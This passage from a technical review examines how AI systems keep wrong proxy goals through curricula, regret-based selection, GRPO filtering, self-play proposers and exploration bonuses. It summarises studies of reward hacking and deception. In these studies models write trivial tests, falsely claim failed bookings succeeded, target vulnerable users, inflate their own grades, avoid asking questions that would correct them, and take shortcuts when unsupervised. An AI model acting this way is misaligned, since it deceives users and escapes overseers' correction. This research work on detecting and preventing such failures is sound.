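|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Takes the money | 9.9 | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 |
| Both doctor | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the mother | 5.0 | Asks the father | 2.45 |
| Both banker or both doctor, with equal chances | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

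The case where both parents would say doctor is the closest to an agent avoiding distinguishing tasks. As long as the standard agent asks nobody, it values the money at half of 10, so taking the money has an expected value of 4.9. If it asked, its goal would become doctor and it would earn less than 1 at best. So over many rounds of training, it learned not to ask. It scored 4.9 by its own measure, against 0.9 for the counterfactual agent, but its true reward was negative.

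### What carries over to choosing tasks

Neither paper gives a system a known proxy goal and lets it choose its tasks, so any conclusion about that case is an inference.

Krueger and colleagues' result applies here only if avoiding distinguishing tasks raises the score, which depends on how designers treat skipped tasks. In the earlier example, the system passes 900 ordinary tasks and fails 100 distinguishing ones. If designers leave skipped tasks out of the success rate, skipping the distinguishing tasks raises it from 90% to 100%. If they count skipped tasks as failures, the rate stays at 90%. If they count only the number of passes, the system gets 900 either way, unless its attempts are limited. With 500 attempts, it would pass 450 tasks on average by choosing at random and 500 by choosing only ordinary ones.

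In the unit tests, steering is rewarded in a later round, so short-sighted training can hide the incentive. But when a system picks a task and gets its score straight away, ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce that choice without an outer loop. Context swapping wouldn't prevent this, because the system could choose easy tasks in every environment it moved to. That method might help when a system influences which tasks it gets later, for example by discouraging users from returning with hard questions.

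*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about short horizons in general. In one example, a recommender that influences a user loses 100 points at first and then earns 100 at each later step, so influence increases its total reward only over a horizon of at least three steps. Clickbait earns reward immediately, but users then lose trust in the recommendations, so a longer horizon can remove the incentive to use it. Changing the horizon therefore isn't guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

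Armstrong and colleagues' result applies less directly. They study agents whose experience determines which reward function counts as correct. In CoinRun, the game from the first section, the coin is worth 10 points whichever levels the agent plays. Choosing levels affects what the agent learns and what its designers see, but not which goal is correct, so the agent cannot rig the goal.

The result applies better when people adjust the reward in response to what a system does. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that humans can change at run time to be riggable. A system in such a process that avoids distinguishing tasks might also keep people from making a correction that would lower its reward. But the agent in the grid learned to avoid asking the question by playing the same situation many times, including times when it did ask. A system whose designers correct it only once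 would have no such experience to learn from, so it would have to predict the correction.

A counterpart to the counterfactual remedy is to score a system on the tasks that would have come up without its influence, but someone then has to work out what those tasks would have been.

### Language models that shape their own tests

The closest experiment with a language model is in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), where Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote test cases and received a reward if each test was valid and correct, regardless of how well the tests covered the problem. It then wrote a program and received a reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed.

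With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. For example, all the tests might have the same right answer, so a program could pass by always returning that answer. The model didn't write the tests that would have distinguished such a program from a real solution. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests.

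The researchers also trained the model with their method, MONA, which rewards each step based only on its immediate result and an overseer's judgement of whether it will be useful later. Both methods used the same rewards, but under MONA the score for the program no longer affected how the model learned to write tests. The model earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests. This worked because the model wrote the tests and the program in separate steps. MONA wouldn't stop a model from cheating within one step, for instance by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

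The experiment links a model's influence over its tests to a failure that those tests miss. But it doesn't start with a known wrong goal, and the model writes its tests rather than choosing among tasks that others set. To leave room for improvement, the researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They suspect that this affected what it explored.

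The MONA researchers found the same contrast in a small grid game where an agent can block a camera and collect its reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirmed this using their published code. It also replaced the ideal overseer with learned approval, but the resulting agents did not yet perform the task as well as agents trained with the original method.

Models can also learn to influence the people who score them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and users couldn't see the error. They tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked, to carry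 on as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the user should travel at all, which could lead the user to drop the task the model had failed.

In a simulated therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from the conversation and behaved appropriately with almost everybody else. An inspector who checks 100 randomly chosen users would have about a 13% chance of seeing none from this vulnerable group (0.98^100). The revealing cases are rare here even though the model doesn't choose its users. Standard tests often showed little or no increase in flattery or toxic language.

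A model that controls its score can raise its reward without influencing its tasks. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models on three tasks, with the models' own grades as the reward. On summaries, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. The models' grades for summaries exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92. When the models still graded themselves but the grades no longer affected the reward, the gap fell to about 0.55. The reward therefore caused only part of the inflation on this task, and the rest was overconfidence.

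In all these experiments, training rewarded the behaviour, and the results can occur without a model planning to hide a goal. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed in experiments that language models can also deliberately influence the outcome of their own training.

### Outer loops in recent systems

Krueger and colleagues' warning about population-based training also applies to other methods that select among whole systems. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists population-based training and economic competition among the pressures that could favour AI forecasters whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. But an outer loop doesn't always make the problem worse.

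*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrites the software around an AI research agent and selects among the results. To limit the risk of exploitation, the process gives the agent one signal to work with and uses another to select agents. On a separate set of 38 programming cases, the starting agent exploited flaws in the scoring 55% of the time, a later version 39% and a still later one 32%. This shows that selection can reduce an unwanted behaviour that the selection score never measured. However, the total drop is about nine cases, and the experiment doesn't identify which rewrites caused it or measure whether agents influence their future tasks.

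Some systems change the evaluator as well as the agents. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) keeps the objective fixed within each stage of its search and allows it to change only between stages. In the envelope example, the message would stay fixed while agents compete within a stage, but what happens in that stage might still influence the next message. The evaluator improved the agents' work on two coding benchmarks, but that doesn't tell us whether agents could exploit this influence.

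Training can also reward the choice of tasks directly, and the reward may favour hard tasks. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) analyses a version of the proposer-and-solver set-up from the first section in which a filter selects which problems enter training. The proposer gets more reward for harder problems. If a proxy goal makes the solver fail a distinguishing task, training therefore rewards the proposer for writing more tasks like it, as long as the answer key is correct and the filter lets them through.

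## Do automatic curricula hide a wrong goal or bring it out?

Automatic curricula differ in how they treat a task the system keeps failing. Some repeat the task because the system still has a lot to gain from it, which tends to reveal a wrong goal. Others drop it because the system learns nothing from failing every time, which can leave a wrong goal in place.

The most direct evidence comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so a mouse that went to the corner usually did as well as one that looked for cheese. The researchers compared training on a fixed random mix of mazes with training on mazes where the mouse had high *regret*, meaning that it did much worse than the best possible result for that maze.

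### What counts as a distinguishing level

Let V(π, θ) be the average reward that a policy π earns on level θ by the standard of the intended goal. The regret of π on that level is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible reward for the intended goal.

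If the cheese is in the corner, every shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner, stay there and earn nothing. But a mouse may also run into the cheese on its way to the corner, so the definition requires only that some policy with the proxy goal does badly.

### Why ordinary training can leave the proxy goal in place

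Reinforcement learning usually aims for the highest average reward over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice only gets close. The paper therefore allows a shortfall of up to ε, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, and let all other levels be non-distinguishing.

The first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, some policy counts as good enough in training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, and then falls more than βC short of the best possible reward. The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

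For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerated shortfall is 0.02. The policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of levels are distinguishing after deployment and C is 0.5, its average loss is then more than 0.45.

The theorem shows only that ordinary training can stop at such a policy. The outcome also depends on which goal is easier to learn. In one of the paper's tasks, a mouse had to reach cheese that usually lay on a dish. The input marked the cheese's position once and the dish's position six times, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers marked each position only once, all the training methods became fairly robust, even with few levels that distinguished the two goals.

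### What minimax regret guarantees

*Minimax regret* ranks policies by their worst-case regret instead of their average regret. An adversary, in practice a program, picks the mix of levels on which the policy has the most regret. The goal of training is to find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret. Researchers call this way of generating training tasks *unsupervised environment design*.

According to the second theorem, any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also earns within ε of the best possible reward on every mix of levels, including the mix it meets after deployment. The proof assumes that a policy can see the whole level, so a single policy could act optimally on every level. That policy would have zero regret everywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on the adversary's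 mix, and no other mix can give it more regret.

In the example, the proxy policy's regret averages 0.01 but exceeds 0.5 on distinguishing levels. The adversary would pick only those levels, so the policy would no longer pass. This holds however rare the levels were in the original mix, as long as the adversary can find them. If the adversary finds only nearly the worst mix, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

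The theorem's guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything, because some regret is unavoidable when two levels look alike but call for different actions. If the worst mix of levels leaves an unavoidable regret of 0.3, the theorem allows a shortfall of up to 0.3 + ε even on levels where the agent could have had none, since improving there doesn't lower the worst case.

*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes a related problem, in which a curriculum changes how often an agent encounters conditions it can't observe. For example, if a mouse can't see the cheese and trains mostly on mazes with the cheese far from the corner, it may search the corner last even in mazes where the cheese is usually there, and the curriculum would have replaced one mistaken expectation with another.

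### If the reward is wrong, so is the regret

The most serious objection to regret-based selection is that the selector calculates regret from the training reward. If that reward is wrong on distinguishing levels, regret doesn't reveal the error. If the robot arm in the first section earned as much by flipping the Lego block as by stacking it, its regret was zero, and regret would not have led the selector to pick stacking tasks.

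Regret-based selection could even teach the wrong goal. In the boat race, circling for points scored higher than racing. A boat that raced properly would have high regret, measured in points, so the selector would keep choosing the course until the boat learned to circle. This follows from the definition of regret, but the maze experiments didn't test it, because their rewards were correct.

The same objection applies to language models that learn from automatic checkers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that when a model learns to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts, its average reward can rise while its performance on the intended task falls. The order of training tasks can affect when this exploitation starts. *SimHack* (2026) used a simulator to compare eight ways of ordering coding tasks, and the orderings that did best in the simulator delayed exploitation in real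 training. But the flaw remained, and a delay alone doesn't show that the reward is wrong.

One possible answer is to calculate regret under several assumptions about the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, looking for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over a range of assumptions about how closely the measured reward tracks the true one. In the Lego example, flipping the block would have high regret if one of the candidate rewards required the red block to rest on the blue one, but the designers would have to think to include that reward.

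### The maze experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested their theory on three tasks. In the third, the mouse needs a key to open each chest. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests are distinguishing, because a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it needs.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
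|---|---|---|---:|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The researchers trained agents on mixes with 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels, plus 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested them on distinguishing levels. When the percentage was below the shares in the table, agents with ordinary training did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones.

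The researchers also tried two regret-based methods. *Prioritised level replay* draws levels from the same mix, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels. *ACCEL* does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding or removing walls. In the main experiments, these edits didn't turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, though they could produce near-copies of distinguishing levels already in the store.

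In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mix, and some worked with a smaller share. In most cases, the methods picked distinguishing levels much more often than their share of the mix. When given the exact best possible result, ACCEL was robust on all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tried.

Longer ordinary training was not a good substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, ordinary training gradually corrected the goal after more than 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps didn't achieve what most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

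Sometimes the selector only needed to find mild versions of the problem. In one variation, the distinguishing training levels had cheese only in a region around the corner, while the test levels had it anywhere. Ordinary training did badly for every size of region. The regret-based methods picked out the unusual levels and in some cases produced a mouse that could find cheese throughout the maze. But some agents trained with these methods still failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

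### When the selector doesn't know the best possible result

In most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best possible result, so a selector has to estimate it. The researchers estimated regret as the agent's best result so far on a level minus its current average there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training and picked distinguishing levels no more often than chance.

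This happens because an agent rarely opens many chests by luck when there are only three. Suppose a level allows a reward of 3, but the agent has never earned more than 1 there and now averages 1. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0. On an ordinary level where it once earned 3 and now averages 2, the estimate is 1, so the selector ranks the ordinary level higher. As with the decoy in the second section, the agent's usual behaviour never shows that a better result is available.

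Selection also can't increase the share of levels that never appear, so the regret-based methods found no distinguishing levels when the original mix had none and the edits couldn't create any. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese freely, it filled its store with distinguishing levels despite starting with none, and the mouse learned the intended goal. The designers didn't need to know the proxy goal, but they did need an editing program that could move the cheese.

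Giving the agent the levels it does worst on is not enough, because some of them may be unsolvable. When the researchers selected levels by low reward instead of estimated regret in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most training mixes, for instance because walls cut off the cheese. Only about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels were unsolvable. Agents trained with low-reward selection performed badly even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible result on an unsolvable level is zero, which every policy reaches, so its regret is zero.

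### Rules that favour medium difficulty

Many curricula choose tasks by how often the system succeeds instead of estimating regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) scores each level by its *learnability*, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The factor p represents the chance of a useful success, and 1 − p represents the room left to improve. The score is highest when the agent succeeds half the time.

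They proposed this rule after finding that common estimates of regret didn't measure it well. On 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, one standard estimate didn't correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Selectors that used such estimates could waste training on levels the agent had already mastered. Exact regret worked well where the researchers could compute it, and selecting levels by learnability beat the standard methods on several tasks.

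However, the rule has a serious weakness when the agent has learned a wrong goal. If pursuing the proxy goal always fails on a level, p is 0 and so is the level's priority. *Kinetix* (2024) describes this as an advantage because it steers the curriculum away from levels the agent cannot solve. But a success rate of zero can mean either that the level is too hard or that the agent is competently pursuing a different goal.

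The table compares priorities under three rules. It assumes that success is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the level is solvable.

| Success rate on the level | True regret | Best result so far minus average | p(1 − p) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0, never solved | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only true regret prioritizes levels the agent has never solved. Like learnability, the practical estimate of regret gives them no priority, although it ranks rarely solved levels much higher than learnability does.

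Rutherford and colleagues' method reduces this problem by including random levels in training. By default, it tests 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of each training batch from those and half at random. If 10% of random levels are distinguishing and the agent fails them all, the selected half contains none of them as long as the agent has mixed results on at least 1,000 other levels. The share of distinguishing levels in training then falls from 10% to 5%. That could matter in tasks like Cheese in the Corner, where ordinary training needed about 10%.

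The rule can also help if the wrong goal sometimes succeeds by luck. Suppose a maze has two equally short routes to the corner, the cheese lies on one of them, and the mouse picks a route at random. The mouse succeeds half the time, so this maze gets the highest possible priority, while mazes with the cheese in the corner get none once the mouse has mastered them. Training would teach the mouse to take the route with the cheese, but it might not teach the mouse to look for cheese that lies off both routes.

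These effects are inferences from the formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability rules in connection with goal misgeneralization, and suggest that such rules may help to the extent that they select distinguishing levels for training. No known experiment has tested this since.

### Why language-model training drops uniform results

Language-model training often uses a similar rule for a mathematical reason. In *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, a model answers the same question several times, and training compares the answers with each other. As Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, explain, each answer gets a score of

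advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (group standard deviation + a small constant)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the answers in the group are all wrong or all right, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove in *LILO* that, with most existing methods, a model learns nothing from questions it always fails or always passes. Their method favours questions with mixed results and needed up to three times fewer training steps.

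Such questions also waste training time, because generating answers can take 70% to over 90% of a training step, according to measurements that Gholipour and colleagues cite. But *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that choosing which questions to keep or skip changes the training objective, even when the formula for the advantages stays the same.

The multiple-choice models from the first section show what this could mean for a wrong goal. A model that always chooses A gets every attempt right when the answer is A and every attempt wrong when the answer is C, so neither question corrects it. Suppose instead that it chooses A in 94% of its attempts at a question whose answer is C, and gets the rest right. There is then about a 61% chance (0.94^8) that all eight of its attempts fail, and in that case it again learns nothing from the question.

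But if exactly one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failed attempt gets about −0.4. So GRPO can respond strongly to a rare success, whereas in the second section a few successes hardly changed the choices of a learner that compared average rewards. A wrong goal is most likely to survive GRPO when the model almost never does anything else, or when the selector drops the question before a success occurs.

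*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) explains in its overview that some selectors choose questions before the model answers them and others filter them afterwards. DAPO generates the answers first, then drops groups with uniform rewards and replaces them with other questions. The model could not have learned from the dropped groups under GRPO anyway, and the failures remain in the training logs if somebody keeps them. GRESO skips a question more often the more times in a row it has produced uniform results. A series of failures therefore makes further evidence less likely, much as in the hot stove effect, but so does a series of successes.

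*ReNCE* (2026) trains only on questions where at least one attempt succeeds but no more than half do. It permanently removes questions with a success rate above 80%, but questions the model always fails can return later. Questions that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one could therefore make up a growing share of the remaining pool, but the model would train on each one only after an attempt at it succeeded.

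Other methods are more likely to find such a success. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) tries each question a few times and keeps hard ones with rare successes, because the model may be about to learn them. Reinforce-Ada, another method in the overview, keeps generating answers until it has enough right and wrong ones or reaches a limit. At a success rate of 6%, the chance of at least one success would be about 39% with eight attempts and 98% with 64. Extra attempts don't help if the model never departs from its proxy goal.

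*Frontier Learning* (2026) applies regret-based selection to language models. It estimates regret from the model's existing answers and searches for new puzzle, mathematics and graph problems by changing the settings of a problem generator. It outperformed fixed and adaptive alternatives on five tasks, scoring 71.8 against 33.3 on one of them. Its random search could find problems that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one, as ACCEL did when it could move the cheese. However, the experiments measured reasoning ability and did not test which goal a model had learned.

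The order of training matters even if a curriculum eventually includes every task. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, early goals could interfere with later ones, and reversing two stages whose goals shared a feature could significantly change the agent's final preferences. If the tasks that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal are harder than ordinary ones, an easy-to-hard curriculum would introduce them only after the agent had started to learn the proxy.

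### When a model writes its own training tasks

A filter or selector chooses from tasks that somebody else supplied. In the proposer-and-solver systems from the first section, the proposer also invents the tasks, so its reward determines whether it has an incentive to write distinguishing ones.

In *Search Self-play* (2025), where models answer questions with a search tool, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. *Survive or Collapse* uses the same rule. As noted in the previous section, this rewards the proposer for posing distinguishing tasks that the solver fails. The failures would then accumulate in the training record, where somebody could notice them. But they wouldn't correct a solver trained with GRPO, which provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group fails.

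*Absolute Zero*, the baseline for *CompassPlay*, uses the rule from the first section. The proposer earns a reward for failures only if some attempts succeed, and it receives a fixed penalty if all attempts succeed or all fail. A small change in this rule therefore determines whether a task that completely exposes a wrong goal, so that every attempt fails, earns the highest reward or a penalty.

| System | What guides the proposer | If the solver always fails a task | What comes from outside |
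|---|---|---|---|
| *Search Self-play* | Share of failed attempts | Highest reward | Answers fixed in advance |
| *Survive or Collapse* | Share of failed attempts | Highest reward | Program execution |
| *Absolute Zero* | Share of failed attempts, if results are mixed | Penalty | Program execution |
| *CompassPlay*, coding | Similarity to reference problems, if results are mixed | Penalty | Program execution and 32 reference problems |
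| Wilf and colleagues | Requests for a given difficulty | Label "impossible" | Starting problems and a formal verifier |

The last column matters because a model that writes tasks and judges its own answers could otherwise confirm its own mistakes. *Survive or Collapse* tested how much of this an outside check can prevent. Its solver had to predict what a program prints, and a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and printed the same output when run twice. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when the solver's reward depended only on agreement among its own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% with every reward the researchers tried.

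Problems appeared in the training data well before they affected the overall test score. When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the gap between the solver's reward for agreement and its accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40%, the solver was already failing at the kind of task it had trained on, while its average score across several kinds of test stayed near its starting level.

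The filter ensures that each task has a definite answer, but not that the tasks differ in ways that would reveal a proxy goal. A proposer could write thousands of valid programs on which the intended rule and a simpler one give the same output, and the filter would accept them all.

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger check, *formal verification*. The proposer writes a mathematical specification of what a program must do, and the solver writes the program along with a proof. If the verifier accepts the result, the program meets its specification for every permitted input, not just a few test cases. On one set of problems, the trained model solved 66% on the first attempt, compared with 34% for a model trained only on the original problems.

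But the specification may leave out part of what people want. If it requires only a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, and the verifier can't correct such a reward. Even if the specification is right, the solver learns only from solutions that pass, so a task it always fails adds nothing to its training. The system keeps such a task in its pool, retries it in later rounds and can show it to the proposer labelled "impossible". This leaves a better record than dropping the task would, but nobody can tell from the label whether the solver lacks ability or has the wrong goal.

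*CompassPlay* gives the proposer an outside target instead. In its coding experiments, the target was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions, which the proposer never saw. The method calculates the direction in which training on a proposed task would change the solver's weights, then compares it with the direction that would improve the solver on those problems. The closer the two directions are, the more reward the proposer gets. Compared with *Absolute Zero*'s rule, this raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics.

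Correct solutions to the reference problems could be used to reward the proposer for tasks that move the solver towards the intended goal, if the proxy and intended goals disagreed on some of those problems. If the two goals agreed on all 32, the proposer would have little incentive to look for tasks that separate them. Even with a good reference set, the proposer would earn this reward only for tasks that the solver sometimes solves. *CompassPlay* didn't start with a known wrong goal, so it didn't test any of this.

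The method also worked less well when the proposer could see its target. In theorem proving, the reference was the proof of a theorem shown to the proposer. By round 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of that theorem, and many just renamed its parts. With the difficulty-based reward, near-copies fell below 1% by round 40. The researchers suppressed the copying by also rewarding novelty, but a theorem can be worded differently from the original without testing anything new about the solver's goal.

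Starting examples are another outside influence. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 questions that models wrote with and without such examples, using a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. The best way of using examples raised the score to 29.1, higher than the examples' own score of 20.0.

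Yu and colleagues warn that a proposer also extends any bias in its examples, and that ordinary test scores may not show this at first. The risk is greatest in areas such as creative writing, where no program can check the answers. They argue that proposers in these areas tend to favour clean, familiar tasks over rare ones unless they are corrected from outside. If a wrong goal shows only on rare tasks, such a proposer could leave those tasks out even though its reward doesn't penalise them.

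## Do exploration bonuses bring the error to light?

A curriculum chooses a learner's tasks from outside. An *exploration bonus* changes the learner's own choices by adding reward for visiting what is new, uncertain or not yet fully learned. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the general form:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

Here β sets the weight of the bonus. Distinguishing tasks are often unfamiliar to a learner that has avoided them, so a bonus can make them worth attempting even if they score badly. But the learner earns the bonus for any unfamiliar task, whether or not the task reveals anything about the learner's goal. No known experiment has given a bonus to a system with a known proxy goal and let it choose its tasks, so conclusions about that case are inferred from how the bonuses work.

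### What each bonus rewards

| Bonus | Formula | What it draws the learner towards |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | b ÷ √N, after N visits | Situations it has rarely visited |
| Upper confidence bound | √(2 ln t ÷ n), added to the average reward, after n tries in t rounds | Options that might still turn out best |
| Prediction error | Distance between the predicted and actual next observation | Whatever it predicts badly |
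| Learning progress | Earlier prediction error − current prediction error | Whatever it is getting better at predicting |

According to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the count bonus is close to optimal in small worlds, where a program can count every situation separately. In larger worlds, the same image or sentence may never recur exactly. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore uses *pseudo-counts*, which come from a model that estimates how probable each situation is. If seeing a maze once more raises its estimated probability from ρ to ρ′, its pseudo-count is about

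1 ÷ (ρ′/ρ − 1)

A maze whose probability rises by 10% counts as seen 10 times, and one whose probability doubles counts as seen once.

In the 1,000-round example from the second section, ordinary tasks give a reward of 1 and distinguishing tasks give 0, and a greedy learner never returned to the distinguishing tasks. A learner that follows the upper confidence bound attempts about 11 of them in 1,000 rounds and about 16 in 10,000. It keeps returning because the bonus for a neglected option slowly grows, but the visits become rare. If the bonus is instead b/√n with b = 3, the learner attempts at most nine distinguishing tasks, however long it continues. After nine attempts the bonus has fallen to 1, which is no more than the reward for an ordinary task without any bonus.

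A bonus for prediction error may not favor distinguishing tasks. In CoinRun, an agent that knows how the game moves can predict the next image about as well when the coin lies on a ledge as when it lies at the end of the level. The agent's mistake is about the reward, which this bonus doesn't measure. A bonus for learning progress can also miss these tasks if designers measure progress by the learner's score. A learner that always fails a task makes no progress on it, so the task earns no bonus, just as it got no priority under the learnability rule in the previous section.

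### Novelty depends on what the learner tells apart

Suppose the mouse from the maze experiments has been through 990 mazes with the cheese in the corner and 10 with the cheese elsewhere, and earns a bonus of b/√n, where n is its count for that kind of maze. If its internal description of a maze leaves out where the cheese is, all 1,000 mazes share one count, and the next maze earns about b/32 wherever the cheese is. If the mouse counts the two kinds separately, the next maze with the cheese outside the corner earns about b/3, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary one.

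The bonus also fails if the mouse counts too finely. If it treats every arrangement of walls as new, each new maze earns the full b, so the bonus doesn't favor unusual mazes. The description of each maze has to include the cheese's position and leave out most of the walls. Designers who knew to describe mazes this way would already know a good deal about which ones to test.

Some methods deliberately leave information out of the agent's description of its environment. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes one that tries to keep only features the agent can affect, so that irrelevant changes don't distract it. A CoinRun agent can't move the coin, and if it runs past the coin, it doesn't collect it either. The description might therefore omit the coin's position, which distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy.

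*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) calls measuring novelty at scale a central challenge. Two answers can describe the same method in different words, or different methods in nearly the same words.

### Noise and endless novelty

A bonus for prediction error has a well-known weakness, the *noisy-TV problem*. A screen that shows random images stays unpredictable however long the learner watches, so the learner keeps getting the bonus. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a TV in a maze, gave the agent an action that changed the channel, and confirmed that this kind of randomness can be a problem. According to the paper, a learner can also get stuck without true randomness if its model is too weak or it can't see enough of its surroundings.

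*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested a learner with a classic prediction-error bonus in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells always showed the same thing, and the other half showed 200 new random binary digits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the learner's error on the predictable half was 7.11, no better than the average error of about 7.07 that the best possible predictor would have on the random half.

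Another common bonus, *random network distillation*, is the error a network makes as it learns to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, so it doesn't require predicting the next observation. This error should fall as a situation becomes familiar. But in a maze experiment in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), where the agent could switch on a screen of white noise at any time, the bonus was highest at the screen.

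Rewarding learning progress can steer a learner away from pure noise, because its prediction error there doesn't shrink, but it doesn't necessarily help with endless novelty. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a screen showing an infinite series of new images could trap a curious learner forever. A pool of ordinary tasks could have much the same effect if it is too large to exhaust and each task has new names, numbers or scenery.

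### Reaching the task without the right feedback

Even if a bonus leads the learner to a distinguishing task, the visit can correct the error only if the feedback there is right. CoinRun provides the right feedback, and randomly placed coins did help the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained.

An agent's actions may also affect whether it sees its reward, and *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies such settings. Suppose a robot sees its score for watering plants only if it first presses a button, and pressing loses it a point. Pressing the button never looks like the highest-scoring action, however optimistic the robot is about the plants, so it may never learn its score. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, show that optimistic exploration can fail in such settings before resolving the uncertainty.

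Wrong feedback is harder to overcome. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes in text versions of small grid games. The models learned from a visible reward, while the researchers tracked a hidden score that measured the intended behaviour. The two games with misspecified rewards went wrong for different reasons.

In Boat Race, the models are supposed to complete laps but earn reward for crossing arrow tiles. They learned to step on and off a single arrow. The two largest models reached a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have earned a visible reward of about 50, so a model that tried it would have had a reason to switch.

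In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut always lowers the hidden score but lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. The largest model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration for the problem in both games. But better exploration alone could not have fixed it in Absent Supervisor, because without a supervisor the longer, safe route earns less visible reward than the shortcut.

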